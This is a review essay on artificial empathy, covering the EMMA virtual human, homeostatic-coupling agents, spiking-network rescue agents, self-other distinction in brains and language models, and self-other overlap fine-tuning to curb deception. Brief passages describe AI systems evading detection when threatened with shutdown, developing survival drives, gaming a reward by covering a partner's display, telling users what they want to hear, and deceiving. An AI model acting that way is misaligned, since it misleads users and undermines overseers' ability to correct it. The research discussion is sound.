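Double appraisal works on a copy, so the character's own emotions never change. EMMA, a virtual human built at Bielefeld University, comes closer to affective matching. *Empathy and its Modulation in a Virtual Human* (Boukricha, Wachsmuth and colleagues) describes how EMMA responds to the facial expressions of another virtual human, MAX.

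EMMA's software represents an emotion as a point in a space with three dimensions: pleasure, arousal (how excited or calm someone is) and dominance (how much in control). To link faces to this space, 353 people rated 3,517 randomly generated expressions of EMMA's face. When MAX's face changes, EMMA works out which of her own 44 facial movements would produce that expression, and looks up the emotion that goes with them. If the emotion is strong enough, or has changed sharply enough, it becomes the basis of an empathic emotion:

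resulting emotion = own + k · (other's − own)

The number k is a weighted average of factors such as how much EMMA likes MAX and how well she knows him, each between 0 and 1. Suppose EMMA's pleasure is 0.8 and MAX's face indicates −0.4. With k = 0 she stays at 0.8, with k = 1 she moves all the way to −0.4, and with k = 0.5 she ends up at 0.2. If the result is too far from MAX's emotion, the program suppresses it. Otherwise it calculates a degree of empathy, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 at the edge of the permitted region:

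degree = (1 − distance ÷ largest permitted distance)²

In the evaluation, 30 participants each watched 24 videos in which a woman called Lisa compliments EMMA and then insults MAX. EMMA is happy, and MAX becomes angry. EMMA then tells Lisa off. EMMA says the same words in all three versions of each dialogue, but her facial expression and voice depend on how much she likes MAX. Participants rated her on scales from −3 to +3.

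| EMMA's liking for MAX | Mood in her face | Mood in her voice | Feeling with MAX | Relationship to MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | −0.44 | −0.55 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 1 | −1.55 | −1.59 | 1.61 | 1.44 |

The three settings differed significantly on every scale. Participants could evidently read EMMA's expressions, and they took a closer match with MAX's mood as a sign of more empathy. The positive ratings in the first row may be due to her words, since she defended MAX even while smiling. But the same faces drawn by hand would presumably have received the same ratings, so the study cannot show that it matters whether the expression comes from an emotion inside the program.

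EMMA's response also doesn't depend on why MAX is angry, so she would show the same annoyance whether Lisa had insulted him or he had lost a bet. Boukricha and colleagues describe an earlier model, by Rodrigues and colleagues, that infers the other character's emotion from outward cues and also appraises the event as if it had happened to the observer. The model produces a stronger empathic emotion when the two results agree. People who watched a short scene with four characters using this model saw more empathy in it than in a version without the model.

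*Empathy in Virtual Agents and Robots* (Paiva, Leite and colleagues, 2017) defines an empathic agent as one that can put itself in another's emotional situation and respond appropriately. It is not always appropriate to match a person's mood or to be pleased for them. In a competitive card game, the virtual agent MAX cheered whenever its human opponent won, and players found this odd. A version of MAX with no emotions irritated them most.

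*Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, a review chapter from March 2026, contrasts older systems, which follow a psychological theory programmed into them, with large language models, which learn to produce empathic replies from huge amounts of text. The language models are far better at conversation but often lack the control and theoretical basis of the older systems. For example, a designer can look up why EMMA frowned and change the number responsible. Robots also still struggle to time their responses to a person's speech and movements. According to the chapter, both approaches focus on how a machine expresses empathy and leave open whether it feels anything.

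### Agents that must stay fed

Living things keep internal conditions, such as temperature and blood sugar, within a range compatible with life. This is called homeostasis, and some neuroscientists think feelings arose from it. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) gave simple learning agents an energy level to maintain and tested when one would feed another. They took the idea from experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh when only one could reach it.

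Each agent has a drive, D, which measures how far its energy is from the ideal level. Its reward at each step is the fall in that drive, multiplied by a constant β:

r = β · (D before − D after)

In the first environment, one agent, the Possessor, has food and can either eat it or pass it to the other, the Partner, which can take no actions. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10 per cent chance of becoming low at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row. Eating also prevents an agent's energy from becoming low during that step, so a Possessor that considers only its own energy always does best to eat.

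The researchers then let the Partner's drive count towards the Possessor's:

D = D_possessor + w · D_partner, with w = 0.5

Yoshida and Man call this homeostatic coupling, or affective empathy. The drive is about 3.00 at a low energy level and about 0.05 at a high one, so feeding a hungry Partner lowers the Possessor's total drive by half the difference, or about 1.47. They compared four kinds of Possessor, each over 20 training runs.

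| Possessor | Sees the Partner's energy | Has the Partner's drive added to its own | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passed food often, whether or not the Partner was hungry |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Passed food more selectively, when the Partner was hungry |

The second environment is a row of five squares with the Partner stuck at the left end and the food at the right. The Possessor has to fetch the food and can then eat it or carry it to the Partner. Energy now varies continuously, with an ideal level of 0, and drive is the square of the energy level. With β = 100, raising the Partner from −0.5 to −0.4 lowers its drive from 0.25 to 0.16 and gives a coupled Possessor a reward of 100 × 0.5 × 0.09 = 4.5. Feeding a Partner that is already at 0.2 raises its drive from 0.04 to 0.09 and reduces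 the Possessor's reward by 2.5. Possessors that could not see the Partner's energy fed it at many different energy levels, so its drive varied widely.

In the third environment, both agents move around a flat field, and either can collect, eat or pass food. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move and depends on its partner to bring it food. At every step, each agent also has a small chance of an accident that drops its energy to that level. Coupled agents learned to feed a stranded partner. In one recorded run, an agent fetched a food pellet for its partner, which recovered enough to move again. Agents without coupling did not learn to help in either of the larger environments, even when they could see their partner's energy.

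### Reading hunger from a display

The first experiments gave the Possessor the Partner's true energy level. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) replaced this with an outward display, five numbers that stand in for a facial expression. Both agents have the same fixed neural network, with random weights, which turns their energy into this display.

The Possessor knows its own energy and can see its own display, so it can train a second network, the decoder, to recover one from the other. Training reduces the average squared error:

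loss = average of (decoder(own display) − own energy)²

The Possessor then applies the decoder to the Partner's display to estimate the Partner's energy. Mohamed and colleagues estimated others' rewards in a similar way, but from observed actions instead of displays.

The table shows the average number of steps both agents survived on the row of squares when the Possessor had to decode the Partner's display.

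| | Only observes | Only coupled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained decoder | 342 | 2,147 | 2,812 |
| Untrained decoder | 295 | 1,628 | 1,182 |

Observing without coupling again had little effect. When the Possessor had both observation and coupling, training the decoder more than doubled survival. It made no significant difference whether the Possessor observed the decoded energy or the raw display, as long as the coupling used the decoded energy.

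Coupled agents with untrained decoders still kept their partners alive much longer than agents without coupling, which Yoshida and Man had not expected. They suggest this may be because energy varies continuously on the row of squares, since untrained decoders gave no benefit in the first environment, where energy was only high or low. A random decoder's output still changes when the display changes, so it may sometimes have rewarded feeding by chance. The results also varied greatly between runs.

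The decoder works because both agents express hunger in exactly the same way. If the Partner's display came from a different network, the Possessor would misread it and be unable to detect the error. Bollen's objection to narrow assumptions about how people express themselves also applies here, since this kind of decoder would match each expression to the feeling it usually signals, even in people who express themselves differently.

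### Does helping depend on coupling?

Yoshida and Man conclude that agents with an internal state to regulate help each other only when their states are coupled, and that perceiving need is not enough. Albarracin and colleagues' results in the Prisoner's Dilemma agree that perceiving need is not enough. Whether agents help only when their states are coupled depends on what counts as coupling.

In these experiments, coupling affects only the drive, and the drive affects only the reward. Substituting the coupled drive into the reward formula gives

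r = r_possessor + 0.5 · r_partner

where r_partner is the reward the Partner would get from the change in its own energy. Dividing all rewards by 1.5 does not change which policy is best, and it turns the weights into 2/3 and 1/3. The coupled Possessor is therefore an agent with an other-regarding weight of λ = 1/3, and the uncoupled one has λ = 0. The 2024 paper itself describes the coupling as a term in the agent's reward function. What the comparison shows is that agents help when their reward includes the other's welfare and don't when it leaves it out.

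The "affective" Possessor probably does not share the Partner's state at all. Its network receives the Possessor's own energy level and, on the row of squares, its position and whether it is carrying food. The Partner's hunger changes the score used in training but is not an input to the network that chooses the Possessor's actions. After training, the Possessor would behave the same way whether the Partner was starving or well fed. The "full" Possessor responds to the Partner's hunger, but only because it can also observe that hunger.

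A closer imitation of shared feeling would make the Possessor's own energy reading fall when the Partner goes hungry, which would be a kind of emotional contagion. Schaich Borg and Read mention rats that freeze when another rat freezes, perhaps only because they do not distinguish the other's fear from their own. Freezing does not help the other rat. Similarly, a Possessor that mistook the Partner's hunger for its own might eat the food itself, so it matters that the agent has a mechanism for labelling whose state is whose.

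Contagion and concern also lead to different behavior when there is an easy way to escape the other's distress. Batson's distressed listener could feel better by leaving the café, and an agent rewarded only for lowering its own drive could benefit from a similar escape. Yoshida and Man's environments don't allow this, because feeding the Partner is the only way to reduce the Partner's share of the drive. Suppose the Possessor could cover the Partner's display, and the decoder read a covered display as an energy level of 0. Covering it would then bring as much reward as feeding a hungry Partner back to the ideal level. An agent rewarded for the Partner's true energy would gain nothing by covering the display.

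Even the finding that selfish agents let their partners starve depends partly on how the reward works. An agent loses reward when it becomes hungry and regains it when it eats, so its rewards nearly cancel out over a long episode, and surviving longer earns it almost nothing. The robot in the cat experiment, by contrast, earned a point for every step it survived. A Possessor with that reward would have a selfish reason to feed the Partner, because the episode ends for both of them if the Partner starves.

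The simplest comparison missing from these experiments is with an agent that has no energy level of its own and only gives weight to the Partner's. Under the formula, such an agent would probably pass food readily, and the benevolent agents in Clean Up helped others even though they had no body to maintain. Shared distress may be one way to produce helping, but these experiments give no reason to think it is the only way.

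### The argument for a vulnerable body

Some researchers believe that machines must be vulnerable themselves before they can be trusted with others' welfare. Christov-Moore, Man, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and colleagues argue this in *Preventing Antisocial Robots* (2023). They object that work on artificial empathy focuses on recognising emotions and performing suitable responses but neglects feeling, and that this neglect risks producing machines that behave like sociopaths.

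Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* describes the reasoning of Damasio and other researchers at the University of Southern California. People with little concern for others can learn to recognise emotions intellectually, but this hardly stops them from doing harm. Programmers cannot use rules to make up for a machine's lack of concern, because a flexible system will meet situations that nobody anticipated. Threatening to shut the system down may only teach it to avoid detection. Damasio therefore thinks an empathic machine has to act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". In 2019 Man and Damasio proposed giving machines internal variables that represent their health or integrity, which bad actions would disrupt and good actions would stabilise.

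A machine that can be damaged can learn about harm without being given a list, which can help it in unforeseen situations. Bussmann and colleagues' robot avoided hurting the cat, although nobody had told it to, because it had learned from its own collisions. Having a body also lets an agent learn what distress looks like, as the decoder did. But the machine learns only about harms it shares with others, so a robot that has run low on battery has learned something relevant to hunger but nothing about asthma or bereavement.

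Being vulnerable does not by itself make an agent considerate. Human sociopaths can be hurt, and Crable notes that they at least fear the consequences for themselves. Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents also had an energy level to protect, but they let their partners starve. The link to others in Damasio's proposal is what produces concern for them, and a designer could in principle build that link without the vulnerable body.

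The experiments do not show that vulnerability is necessary either. Yoshida and Man define vulnerability as a loop in which poor condition makes it harder for an agent to look after itself. Only the open field has such a loop, since agents there lose the ability to move. But coupled Possessors learned to help in the other two environments, where a hungry Possessor can act as well as a well-fed one until the episode ends.

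*Your Robot Will Feel You Now* raises the possibility that making robots feel pain would wrong them. It also warns that a machine driven to reduce its own pain would have something like a survival instinct, and might try to get rid of whatever causes the pain. If the machine feels pain because it shares a person's distress, it could try to get rid of the person who came to it for comfort.

A low energy level may not be a feeling. The chapter compares a low battery to hunger and overheated motors to feeling hot, but points out that nobody thinks a robot vacuum cleaner feels bad when it returns to its charger. Angelica Lim, who co-wrote the chapter, had earlier helped build a robot with a central component, modelled on the brain's insula, that classified physical states as good or bad. The robot learned to connect those states with the tone of voice people used when they praised, scolded or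 comforted it. The chapter suggests that people might find the empathy of a robot with such a history more authentic, but leaves open whether the robot would feel anything.

### Whether empathy requires feeling

*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) argues that empathic AI in medical care is "impossible, immoral, or both". The paper accepts that a machine might become very good at recognising emotions, but it describes a doctor's empathy as imagining what a moment is like for a particular patient, guided by an emotional response to that patient as they talk. This resonance directs the doctor's attention to what matters. A patient who anxiously mentions a recurring headache, for example, may say no more until the doctor responds to the anxiety.

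They cite studies linking empathy to patients who reveal more of their medical history, are more likely to follow treatment, and cope better with bad news. They think a system that only simulates empathy would be manipulative, because it would trigger social responses in the patient without feeling anything itself.

Montemayor and colleagues also reject the idea that empathy could work by inference, where someone observes another person's expression, matches it to the internal state that accompanies a similar expression of their own, and concludes that the other person is in that state. They say people don't do this, because people don't learn that they are sad by noticing that their head is hanging, but they think it is the only method available to a machine. It also fairly describes how Yoshida and Man's decoder works. If the argument is right, the decoder would not be empathising even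 if it were always accurate.

One compromise is to call the machine's version "empathy*" and accept it as good enough. Montemayor and colleagues reply that a machine has no intention to help that could guide its attention, so it would help only by accident. This seems too strong. The Possessor with both observation and coupling passed food more often when the Partner was hungry, and it did so because training had rewarded meeting the Partner's needs. Its help was therefore not accidental, even if one can doubt that it was intentional.

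They also concede that a person giving empathy need not be in any particular conscious state, since their attention belongs on the other person. Their argument therefore depends more on what resonance does, which is to pick out what matters to this patient now. Their claim that a machine cannot do this without biological emotions is then partly a prediction about performance, which could be tested.

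The functional reply is that empathy should mean whatever the task requires. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a review protocol, argues that denying that AI can be empathic because it cannot feel applies a stricter standard than health care normally uses. Definitions there usually require a clinician to understand a patient's feelings and communicate that understanding. Schaich Borg and Read treat consciousness as a separate requirement that some accounts of empathy include and others explicitly drop. They also note that even mistaken concern can be enough for some purposes.

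The evidence about patients partly supports this reply, because the benefits that Montemayor and colleagues list depend on how patients perceive their doctors. *In praise of empathic AI* describes a study in which health professionals compared answers to medical questions on an internet forum and judged ChatGPT's bedside manner better than that of verified doctors. But the professionals were not the patients, and knowing that a reply comes from a machine may change its effect. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* argues that when a system without emotions says it shares someone's sorrow, the statement is untrue however well worded, and listeners will probably not experience it as they would a person's sympathy.

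That objection applies to some uses much more than others. A program that detects that a patient is frightened and explains the next step slowly doesn't have to claim to feel anything. A program that keeps a grieving patient company by saying it is grieving too misleads the patient if they believe it. By Coplan's definition, the first program lacks the affective part of empathy, but the patient may still get what they need from it.

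*Why care resists coding* raises a difficulty that feelings alone would not remove. It describes care as a relationship between people who are vulnerable to each other, in which the carer is answerable for what they do. A program with a well-coupled energy level would still not be answerable to a patient it misunderstood. The paper objects most to systems that replace clinicians in dealing with patients, and much less to those that support clinicians who remain responsible.

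## Keeping track of which states are one's own

An agent that can be hungry and can also respond to someone else's hunger needs to tell the two apart. When Yoshida and Man's agents could observe a partner's energy level, they received it through a separate input, so they could not confuse it with their own. An agent that uses the same network to register its own hunger and to recognise another's could confuse the two.

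Self-other differentiation requires at least two records, one of the agent's own state and one of the other's, and new evidence should change only the record it concerns. If the other's state also affects the agent's own, as in affective matching, the agent has to keep track of what caused its own state. Spaulding, Svetlova and Read, in *The Nature of Empathy*, describe the same requirement in child development. A baby who cries on hearing another baby cry understands that the distress is someone else's only if it can tell self from other and recognises its own distress as a response to the other baby's.

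### Leakage in both directions

Suppose an agent has some food. On a scale from 0 to 1, its energy is 0.8 and its partner's is 0.2. The agent eats the food if it reads its own energy as below 0.7. Otherwise, it passes the food to its partner if it estimates the partner's energy as below 0.3. If its records of both energy levels are accurate, it passes the food.

Now let a fraction κ of one record mix into the other:

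estimate of the partner = (1 − κ) · 0.2 + κ · 0.8

reading of itself = (1 − κ) · 0.8 + κ · 0.2

If κ is 0.25 and only the agent's estimate of its partner is affected, the agent shows egocentric bias. Because it is well fed itself, it underestimates the partner's hunger, putting the partner's energy at 0.35, and keeps the food while the partner goes hungry. If only its reading of itself is affected, the agent shows emotional contagion. It puts its own energy at 0.65 and eats food it does not need, so the partner again goes hungry.

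Setting κ to zero in both formulas would prevent these mistakes, but it would also prevent affective matching. An agent that empathises in Coplan's sense therefore has to let the partner's hunger affect it while still representing its own energy as 0.8.

The virtual human EMMA shows how easily a program can lose this information. Her empathic emotions follow a formula of the same form as the second one above. If her pleasure falls from 0.8 to 0.2 because MAX is angry, the value 0.2 does not show how much of it comes from MAX. The program can recover this only because it also stores MAX's emotion. *Toward Artificial Empathy for Human-Centered Design* (Zhu and Luo, 2023) describes similar proposals that link self-other distinction to a module for regulating emotion. The module adjusts a raw emotional response to suit the agent's mood, its personality and its relationship with the other person.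 This can make the response more fitting but does not by itself record whose emotion started it.

Children seem to catch other people's emotions before they can tell those emotions from their own. Newborns cry when they hear other newborns cry, although some researchers think the babies just find the sound unpleasant. Spaulding and colleagues cite a study of children aged 12 to 24 months in which those with a more advanced awareness of self and other responded more to a distressed peer, even after the researchers controlled for age. The child also has to hold back its own distress and realise that the other child may need something different from what it would need.

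### Running one model twice

Many programs separate self from other by running the same model twice with different contents. Self Other-Modeling does this with its network, and double appraisal does it with a character's emotional state.

A copy protects the agent's own states well, because the program doesn't have to write anything from the copy back into the original. The model of the other is less well protected, because the copy starts with the agent's own contents and keeps any that the program doesn't replace. This is why the simulated partner in Self Other-Modeling already has access to the agent's goal.

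Kuhn and colleagues penalize departures from the original model. This helps when there is little evidence about the other agent, since the observer's own knowledge is a reasonable starting point, but it also pulls every estimate towards that knowledge. Shared weights cause a related problem, because when a Self Other-Modeling agent updates its network after earning a reward, its model of the partner changes too, even if it has learned nothing new about the partner.

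### Labels for ownership

A program can label a state to show whose it is instead of keeping two copies. The philosopher Frédérique de Vignemont and the neuroscientist Tania Singer proposed criteria for empathy in 2006 that require something like this. By their criteria, a person empathises if they are in an emotional state, their state resembles another person's, observing or imagining the other person's state caused it, and they know that the other person is its source. Someone who has only caught another person's mood can meet every condition except the last.

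The computer scientist Jan Treur built agent models on these criteria. Each model is a network of states, such as a feeling or the preparation of an action, that raise or lower one another's activity over time. Some of these states are control states, which represent whose feeling is involved and influence what the agent does about it. In the food example, a hunger signal from the partner would activate a control state for the partner, which would steer the agent towards passing the food instead of eating it.

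With this design, a researcher can weaken one mechanism at a time. Treur's *A Cognitive Agent Model Displaying and Regulating Different Social Response Patterns* draws on theories of mirror neurons, emotion regulation, empathy and autism to produce agents that respond to others in different ways. An agent might fail to offer comfort because it barely registers another's feeling, or because it registers the feeling but does not attribute it to the other. Treur suggests using such agents as virtual characters in games and in training for therapists. *A Computational Analysis of Psychopathy Based on a Network-Oriented Modeling Approach*, by van Dijk and Treur, takes a similar approach to moral decisions, with empathy and fear among the influences.

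These models show that a given set of connections can produce a recognisable pattern of behaviour. They are weaker evidence about why people behave that way, because a designer chose the connections with the pattern in mind, and a different network might produce it too. The models also do not have to discover the label that marks whose state is whose, since the designer provides a place for it.

### Learning from one's own pain

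Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has tried to make the label emerge during learning. The group uses spiking neural networks, in which artificial neurons communicate in brief pulses and the timing of the pulses determines which connections grow stronger. *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (Feng, Zeng and Lu, 2022) begins with an agent that learns what its own pain looks like.

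The agent moves around a grid and predicts where each move will take it. If it hits a dangerous object, its controls fail, and a command to move right may take it left. The program measures damage by the gap between prediction and result:

damage = Σ (predicted position − actual position)²

Any value above zero puts the agent in pain and turns it from green to red, which serves as its facial expression. The agent can see its own colour, and learns from it as follows:

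1. Its pain neurons fire and activate the motor neurons that turn it red.
2. About 200 milliseconds later, while those motor neurons are still firing, the neurons that perceive red fire too.
3. A connection grows stronger when the neuron that sends a pulse fires just before the one that receives it. The neurons that perceive red therefore come to excite the motor neurons for turning red.
4. Those motor neurons also connect back to the pain neurons. After 100 rounds of training, the sight of another red agent is enough to make the pain neurons fire.

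The motor neurons now behave like mirror neurons, firing both when the agent turns red and when it sees red. The network also contains what Feng and colleagues call anti-mirror neurons, which fire when the agent expresses pain but not when it sees another agent do so. Only a separate group of gate neurons can activate them, and seeing red inhibits those gate neurons. When the pain neurons fire, the pain is the agent's own if the anti-mirror neurons fire too, and another agent's if they don't.

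Feng and colleagues tested the trained agent, A, in a task inspired by an experiment in which rats learned to free trapped companions. A second agent, B, wanders through a danger zone behind a wall. A is on the safe side, which has a switch that opens a passage. When B hits the dangerous object and turns red, A's pain neurons fire. At first A touches the switch by accident. B then escapes and turns green, which ends A's shared pain. A treats this relief as a reward and learns the shortest route to the switch. Throughout the task, A's anti-mirror neurons stay silent and A doesn't turn red.

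Feng and colleagues illustrate this with individual runs and give no success rates. They say the agent will help itself if the pain is its own and help the other agent if the pain is the other's, but the task does not test this. During training, A also used a switch to escape its own pain, so an agent that mistook B's pain for its own could press the switch and rescue B by accident. A better test would give the two kinds of pain different remedies, such as a charger for A and a switch for B, and check whether disabling the anti-mirror neurons made A choose the wrong one.

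### Rescue at a cost

The group has also approached the problem through prediction. In *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others* (2022), the AI Ethics and Governance Institute announced a spiking network that uses theory of mind to help other agents avoid danger. Zhao, Feng and colleagues returned to shared distress in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (2024) and added a conflict with the agent's own task.

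Agent A loses 1 for each step and gains 10 for reaching its own target. It can rescue B by going to a different square. Again, A has learned from its own distress what a change of colour means, so its distress neurons fire when B turns red. These neurons suppress a group of dopamine neurons, which represent reward. When B recovers, the dopamine neurons fire more than the network expected, and A receives

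relief = 30 · (actual firing − expected firing)

total reward = task reward + relief

Zhao and colleagues varied A's level of empathy by inhibiting some of its distress neurons, and measured how strongly the rest fired. They trained the agent for 2,000 episodes and counted the rescues in every ten.

| Firing rate of distress neurons | Rescues per ten episodes after training |
|---|---|
| 95% | 10 |
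| 70% | 5 to 9 |
| 45% | 3 to 6 |
| 10% | 0 |

In one run at the highest level of empathy, A had almost reached its target when B got into trouble, but A turned back to help. With no empathy, A went straight to its target even though the rescue square was closer. Agents with intermediate levels helped mainly when the rescue square was nearby. A began to rescue B when relief made up more than 0.473 of the combined reward, so relief had to be worth about 9, compared with 10 for the task.

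These results show that a larger reward for relieving B leads to more rescues, much as a larger other-regarding weight would. A sacrifices fairly little, because it can still reach its target afterwards and loses only the points for the extra steps. The inhibition also acts on the neurons that register A's own distress, so using it to make an agent less empathic should also make the agent less sensitive to its own injuries.

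Zhao and colleagues criticise earlier methods for failing to distinguish clearly between an agent's own emotional states and those of others. Yet the part of their network that chooses actions receives only A's position and a single emotional value, which is −1 for distress and 0 otherwise. They describe no anti-mirror neurons in this version. If A and B could both be in danger, A could not determine from a value of −1 which of them needed help.

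A demonstration with two Nao robots has the same limitation. The blue robot first learned to associate pain with having its arm forcibly bent. When someone bent the red robot's arm, the researchers fed the joint signals into the blue robot's perception neurons, and it called out "Stop it!" That response would be equally suitable if the blue robot had mistaken the red robot's arm for its own, so it doesn't show that the blue robot could tell the two apart.

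### Signs of distress that mislead

An agent that catches distress from a colour can also catch it when another agent fakes that colour. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a version of B that pretended to be in distress half the time when it was safe, and kept getting into trouble after being rescued. Over ten trials of 100 steps, A made 124 genuine rescues and 63 unnecessary ones, and reached its own target in only four trials.

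Zhao and colleagues then had A check B's surroundings against its own experience of what causes distress. A ignored all the false alarms and reached its target in all ten trials. It also made only 12 genuine rescues, because each trial ended once A reached its target. They acknowledge that this deception was easy to detect. Even so, the check gives A evidence that B is in danger beyond A's own distress, which is all that contagion provides.

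Another experiment used three agents and ten snowdrifts. Each time an agent cleared a drift, all three gained 6, but the one that cleared it also lost 4. Agents at the highest empathy level cleared 8.5 drifts on average, compared with 0.3 for those with no empathy. Agents using Empathic DQN cleared 4.6, and ordinary DQN agents cleared 4.3.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to empathy for others. The snow distresses all the agents from the start, so an agent that clears a drift may be relieving its own distress. An ordinary DQN agent cleared many more drifts than the spiking agent with no empathy, although neither had a reason to care about the others. This suggests that differences in how the networks learn also affected the results. Zhao and colleagues did find some sensitivity to others, as agents at the 75 per cent level cleared fewer drifts when paired with a fully empathic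 partner and went back to clearing them steadily when their partner rarely did so.

### Separate learning signals in the brain

A brain could distinguish self from other in either of the ways that programmers have tried. It could process the same kind of signal in a different pattern of activity for each person, like a program that keeps a separate copy for each. Or it could use a common pattern and represent the person's identity separately, like a label. *Agent-specific learning signals for self–other distinction during mentalising* (Ereira, Dolan and Kurth-Nelson, 2018) describes an experiment designed to distinguish these possibilities.

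Researchers recorded magnetic signals from the brains of 38 adults who watched a series of outcomes, such as sunshine or rain, whose probability slowly changed. A second participant in another room saw only part of the series. On a third of trials only the scanned participant saw the outcome, on a third both did, and on the rest the second participant saw an outcome that the scanned participant knew was false. Every few trials, the scanned participants reported either their own estimate of the probability or what they thought the other person's was. The series kept the two estimates uncorrelated, so a participant could not do well by giving the same answer for both.

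Ereira and colleagues modelled learning with prediction errors, the differences between what someone expected and what they saw. Apart from a term for forgetting, a model with leakage updates the participant's own belief B as follows:

new B = B + α · (own prediction error) + κ · (other's prediction error)

Here α is the learning rate and κ is the amount of leakage. A matching formula updates the participant's estimate of the other person's belief. Suppose the participant puts the chance of sunshine at 0.5 and thinks the other person puts it at 0.6. The other person then sees a false report of sunshine, coded as 1, so their prediction error is 0.4. With κ = 0.05, the participant's own belief rises to 0.52, even though the participant knows the report is false.

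Most participants seem to have kept their own beliefs separate from the other person's. They were equally accurate for themselves and the other person, and the model that best fitted the group had no leakage. Using patterns of brain activity about 300 milliseconds after an outcome, a classifier distinguished the participant's prediction errors from the other person's better than chance. To isolate the error signal, Ereira and colleagues subtracted activity on trials with small errors from activity on trials with large ones. This would have cancelled out a label for whose error it was if the label was equally active on both, so the result favours separate patterns for each person's errors.

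The classifier could not do this in a control version, in which participants tracked a fictional computer's false information and imagined acting on it themselves. Participants whose brain patterns separated more clearly in the social version than in the control version also showed less leakage by the same comparison, with a correlation of −0.43. The effects are modest, with some reliable classifications only about one percentage point better than chance. The correlation also does not show that clearer patterns prevent leakage.

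### How experience shifts the boundary

In *Social training reconfigures prediction errors to shape Self-Other boundaries*, Ereira, Hauser and colleagues (2020) tested whether people learn how strongly to distinguish another person from themselves. Participants trained with two partners, each represented by a cartoon figure. They saw the same outcome as one partner on 50 per cent of trials and as the other on 12.5 per cent. The next day, the researchers scanned 40 of the participants as they repeated the task, this time seeing the same outcome as each partner on a third of trials.

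The effects of training lasted. Models with leakage best explained behaviour with the partner who had shared more, while models without it best explained behaviour with the partner who had shared less. A classifier could distinguish participants' own prediction errors from the low-sharing partner's, but not from the high-sharing partner's. With the high-sharing partner, a program trained to estimate the size of participants' own errors could also estimate the size of the partner's.

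Participants judged the true probability less accurately with the high-sharing partner, but they estimated that partner's belief no less accurately. The leakage harmed their own beliefs more because they learned faster for the partner than for themselves, which made κ larger relative to α when they updated their own beliefs. In this task, the main problem resembled contagion more than egocentric bias.

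The training also affected a different task, in which participants counted patterns that a cartoon figure could or could not see. Performance improved with the low-sharing figure and worsened with the high-sharing one. Ereira and colleagues expect people to separate themselves less from friends than from strangers, because friends share more experiences. This may fit a result in *Brain neuromarkers predict self- and other-related mentalizing*, where a brain-based measure was less successful in romantic couples at separating feedback about oneself from feedback about the other person. The paper suggests that people may think of a partner as an extension of themselves.

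These experiments provide good evidence that the boundary can change, but they concern beliefs about probabilities, and shared pain may work differently. Ereira and colleagues also acknowledge that their task requires people to track only two random quantities, so the learning may not be specifically social.

If artificial agents learn in a similar way, whether they learn to separate their own states from a partner's will depend partly on their training environment. An agent that always sees what its partner sees and earns the same rewards can use one record for both, so nothing in training requires it to separate them. The mistake will show only when their circumstances differ. Many of the grid games in this field are fully visible to every agent, so success in them is weak evidence that an agent could keep its own beliefs separate from a partner's different ones.

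### Whether language models keep the distinction

A language model usually processes the whole conversation with a single network, rather than running separate copies of itself for its own beliefs and the user's. Any distinction between the two sets of beliefs therefore has to exist in the network's internal activity. Researchers can look for it by checking which parts of the network respond similarly to the model's and the user's states and which respond differently.

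*Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) does this with a much smaller network, which has two hidden layers of 17 units and can help a partner called Toad. One unit that promotes helping receives input from both "mirror" units, which respond similarly to Toad's distress and the network's own, and "differentiator" units, which help distinguish the two. The helping unit's mirror connections have a total weight of about 0.055, compared with 0.035 for a unit linked to self-preservation. The paper interprets this as a functional counterpart of affective empathy. But connection weights are only indirect evidence of what a unit does. Disabling the mirror units to see whether the network stopped helping would be a more direct test.

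In an early study of language models, *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity as they read short stories, some of which included a character with a false belief. The classifiers could predict whether a statement was true from the character's point of view and whether it was true from that of someone who knew all the facts. Altering the activity along directions found with these classifiers changed the models' performance on questions about belief, which suggests that the models used this information.

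The "self" in this work is the all-knowing reader of a story. This is narrower than a model's own beliefs in a conversation, where the user may be wrong and nobody has supplied the facts. CoSToM reads beliefs from a model's activations, but these are also the beliefs of the speakers in a conversation. Ackerman's behavioural tests did compare self and other, and their results suggest that recent models may track their own states less well than those of others.

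Leakage is often impossible to detect from behaviour alone. Suppose a chatbot gives a correct answer, the user disagrees, and the chatbot changes its answer. The user's belief may have leaked into the chatbot's own. Or the chatbot may still represent its first answer as true but say what the user wants to hear. In that case, it has kept the beliefs separate, and the problem lies in how it chooses its replies.

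A researcher could distinguish these cases by measuring the model's internal estimate of the answer before and after the user objects. The opposite test would give the model a fact the user has not seen and check whether its estimate of the user's belief changes. Researchers could adapt these tests to emotions, for example by checking whether a user's anger changes only the model's representation of the user or also its representation of itself. The tests would be especially useful for models trained to represent self and other more similarly.

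## Training language models to represent self and others alike

A language model that can distinguish its own position from someone else's can use the difference to deceive. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to make models more honest by increasing self-other overlap, the extent to which a model's internal activity is similar when it reasons about itself and about others in similar contexts. They did this by fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. They hope that a model will be less inclined to mislead someone if it works out what to tell that person much as it would work out what to tell itself.

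### The argument from human empathy

Some neuroscientists think empathy depends on brain activity that is partly the same for oneself and for others. Carauleanu and colleagues cite studies of people who have performed extreme acts of altruism. In these people, the anterior insula, a region involved in empathy, responds more similarly than usual to their own distress and to someone else's. People with psychopathic traits show less of this overlap in response to pain and are more likely to deceive and manipulate.

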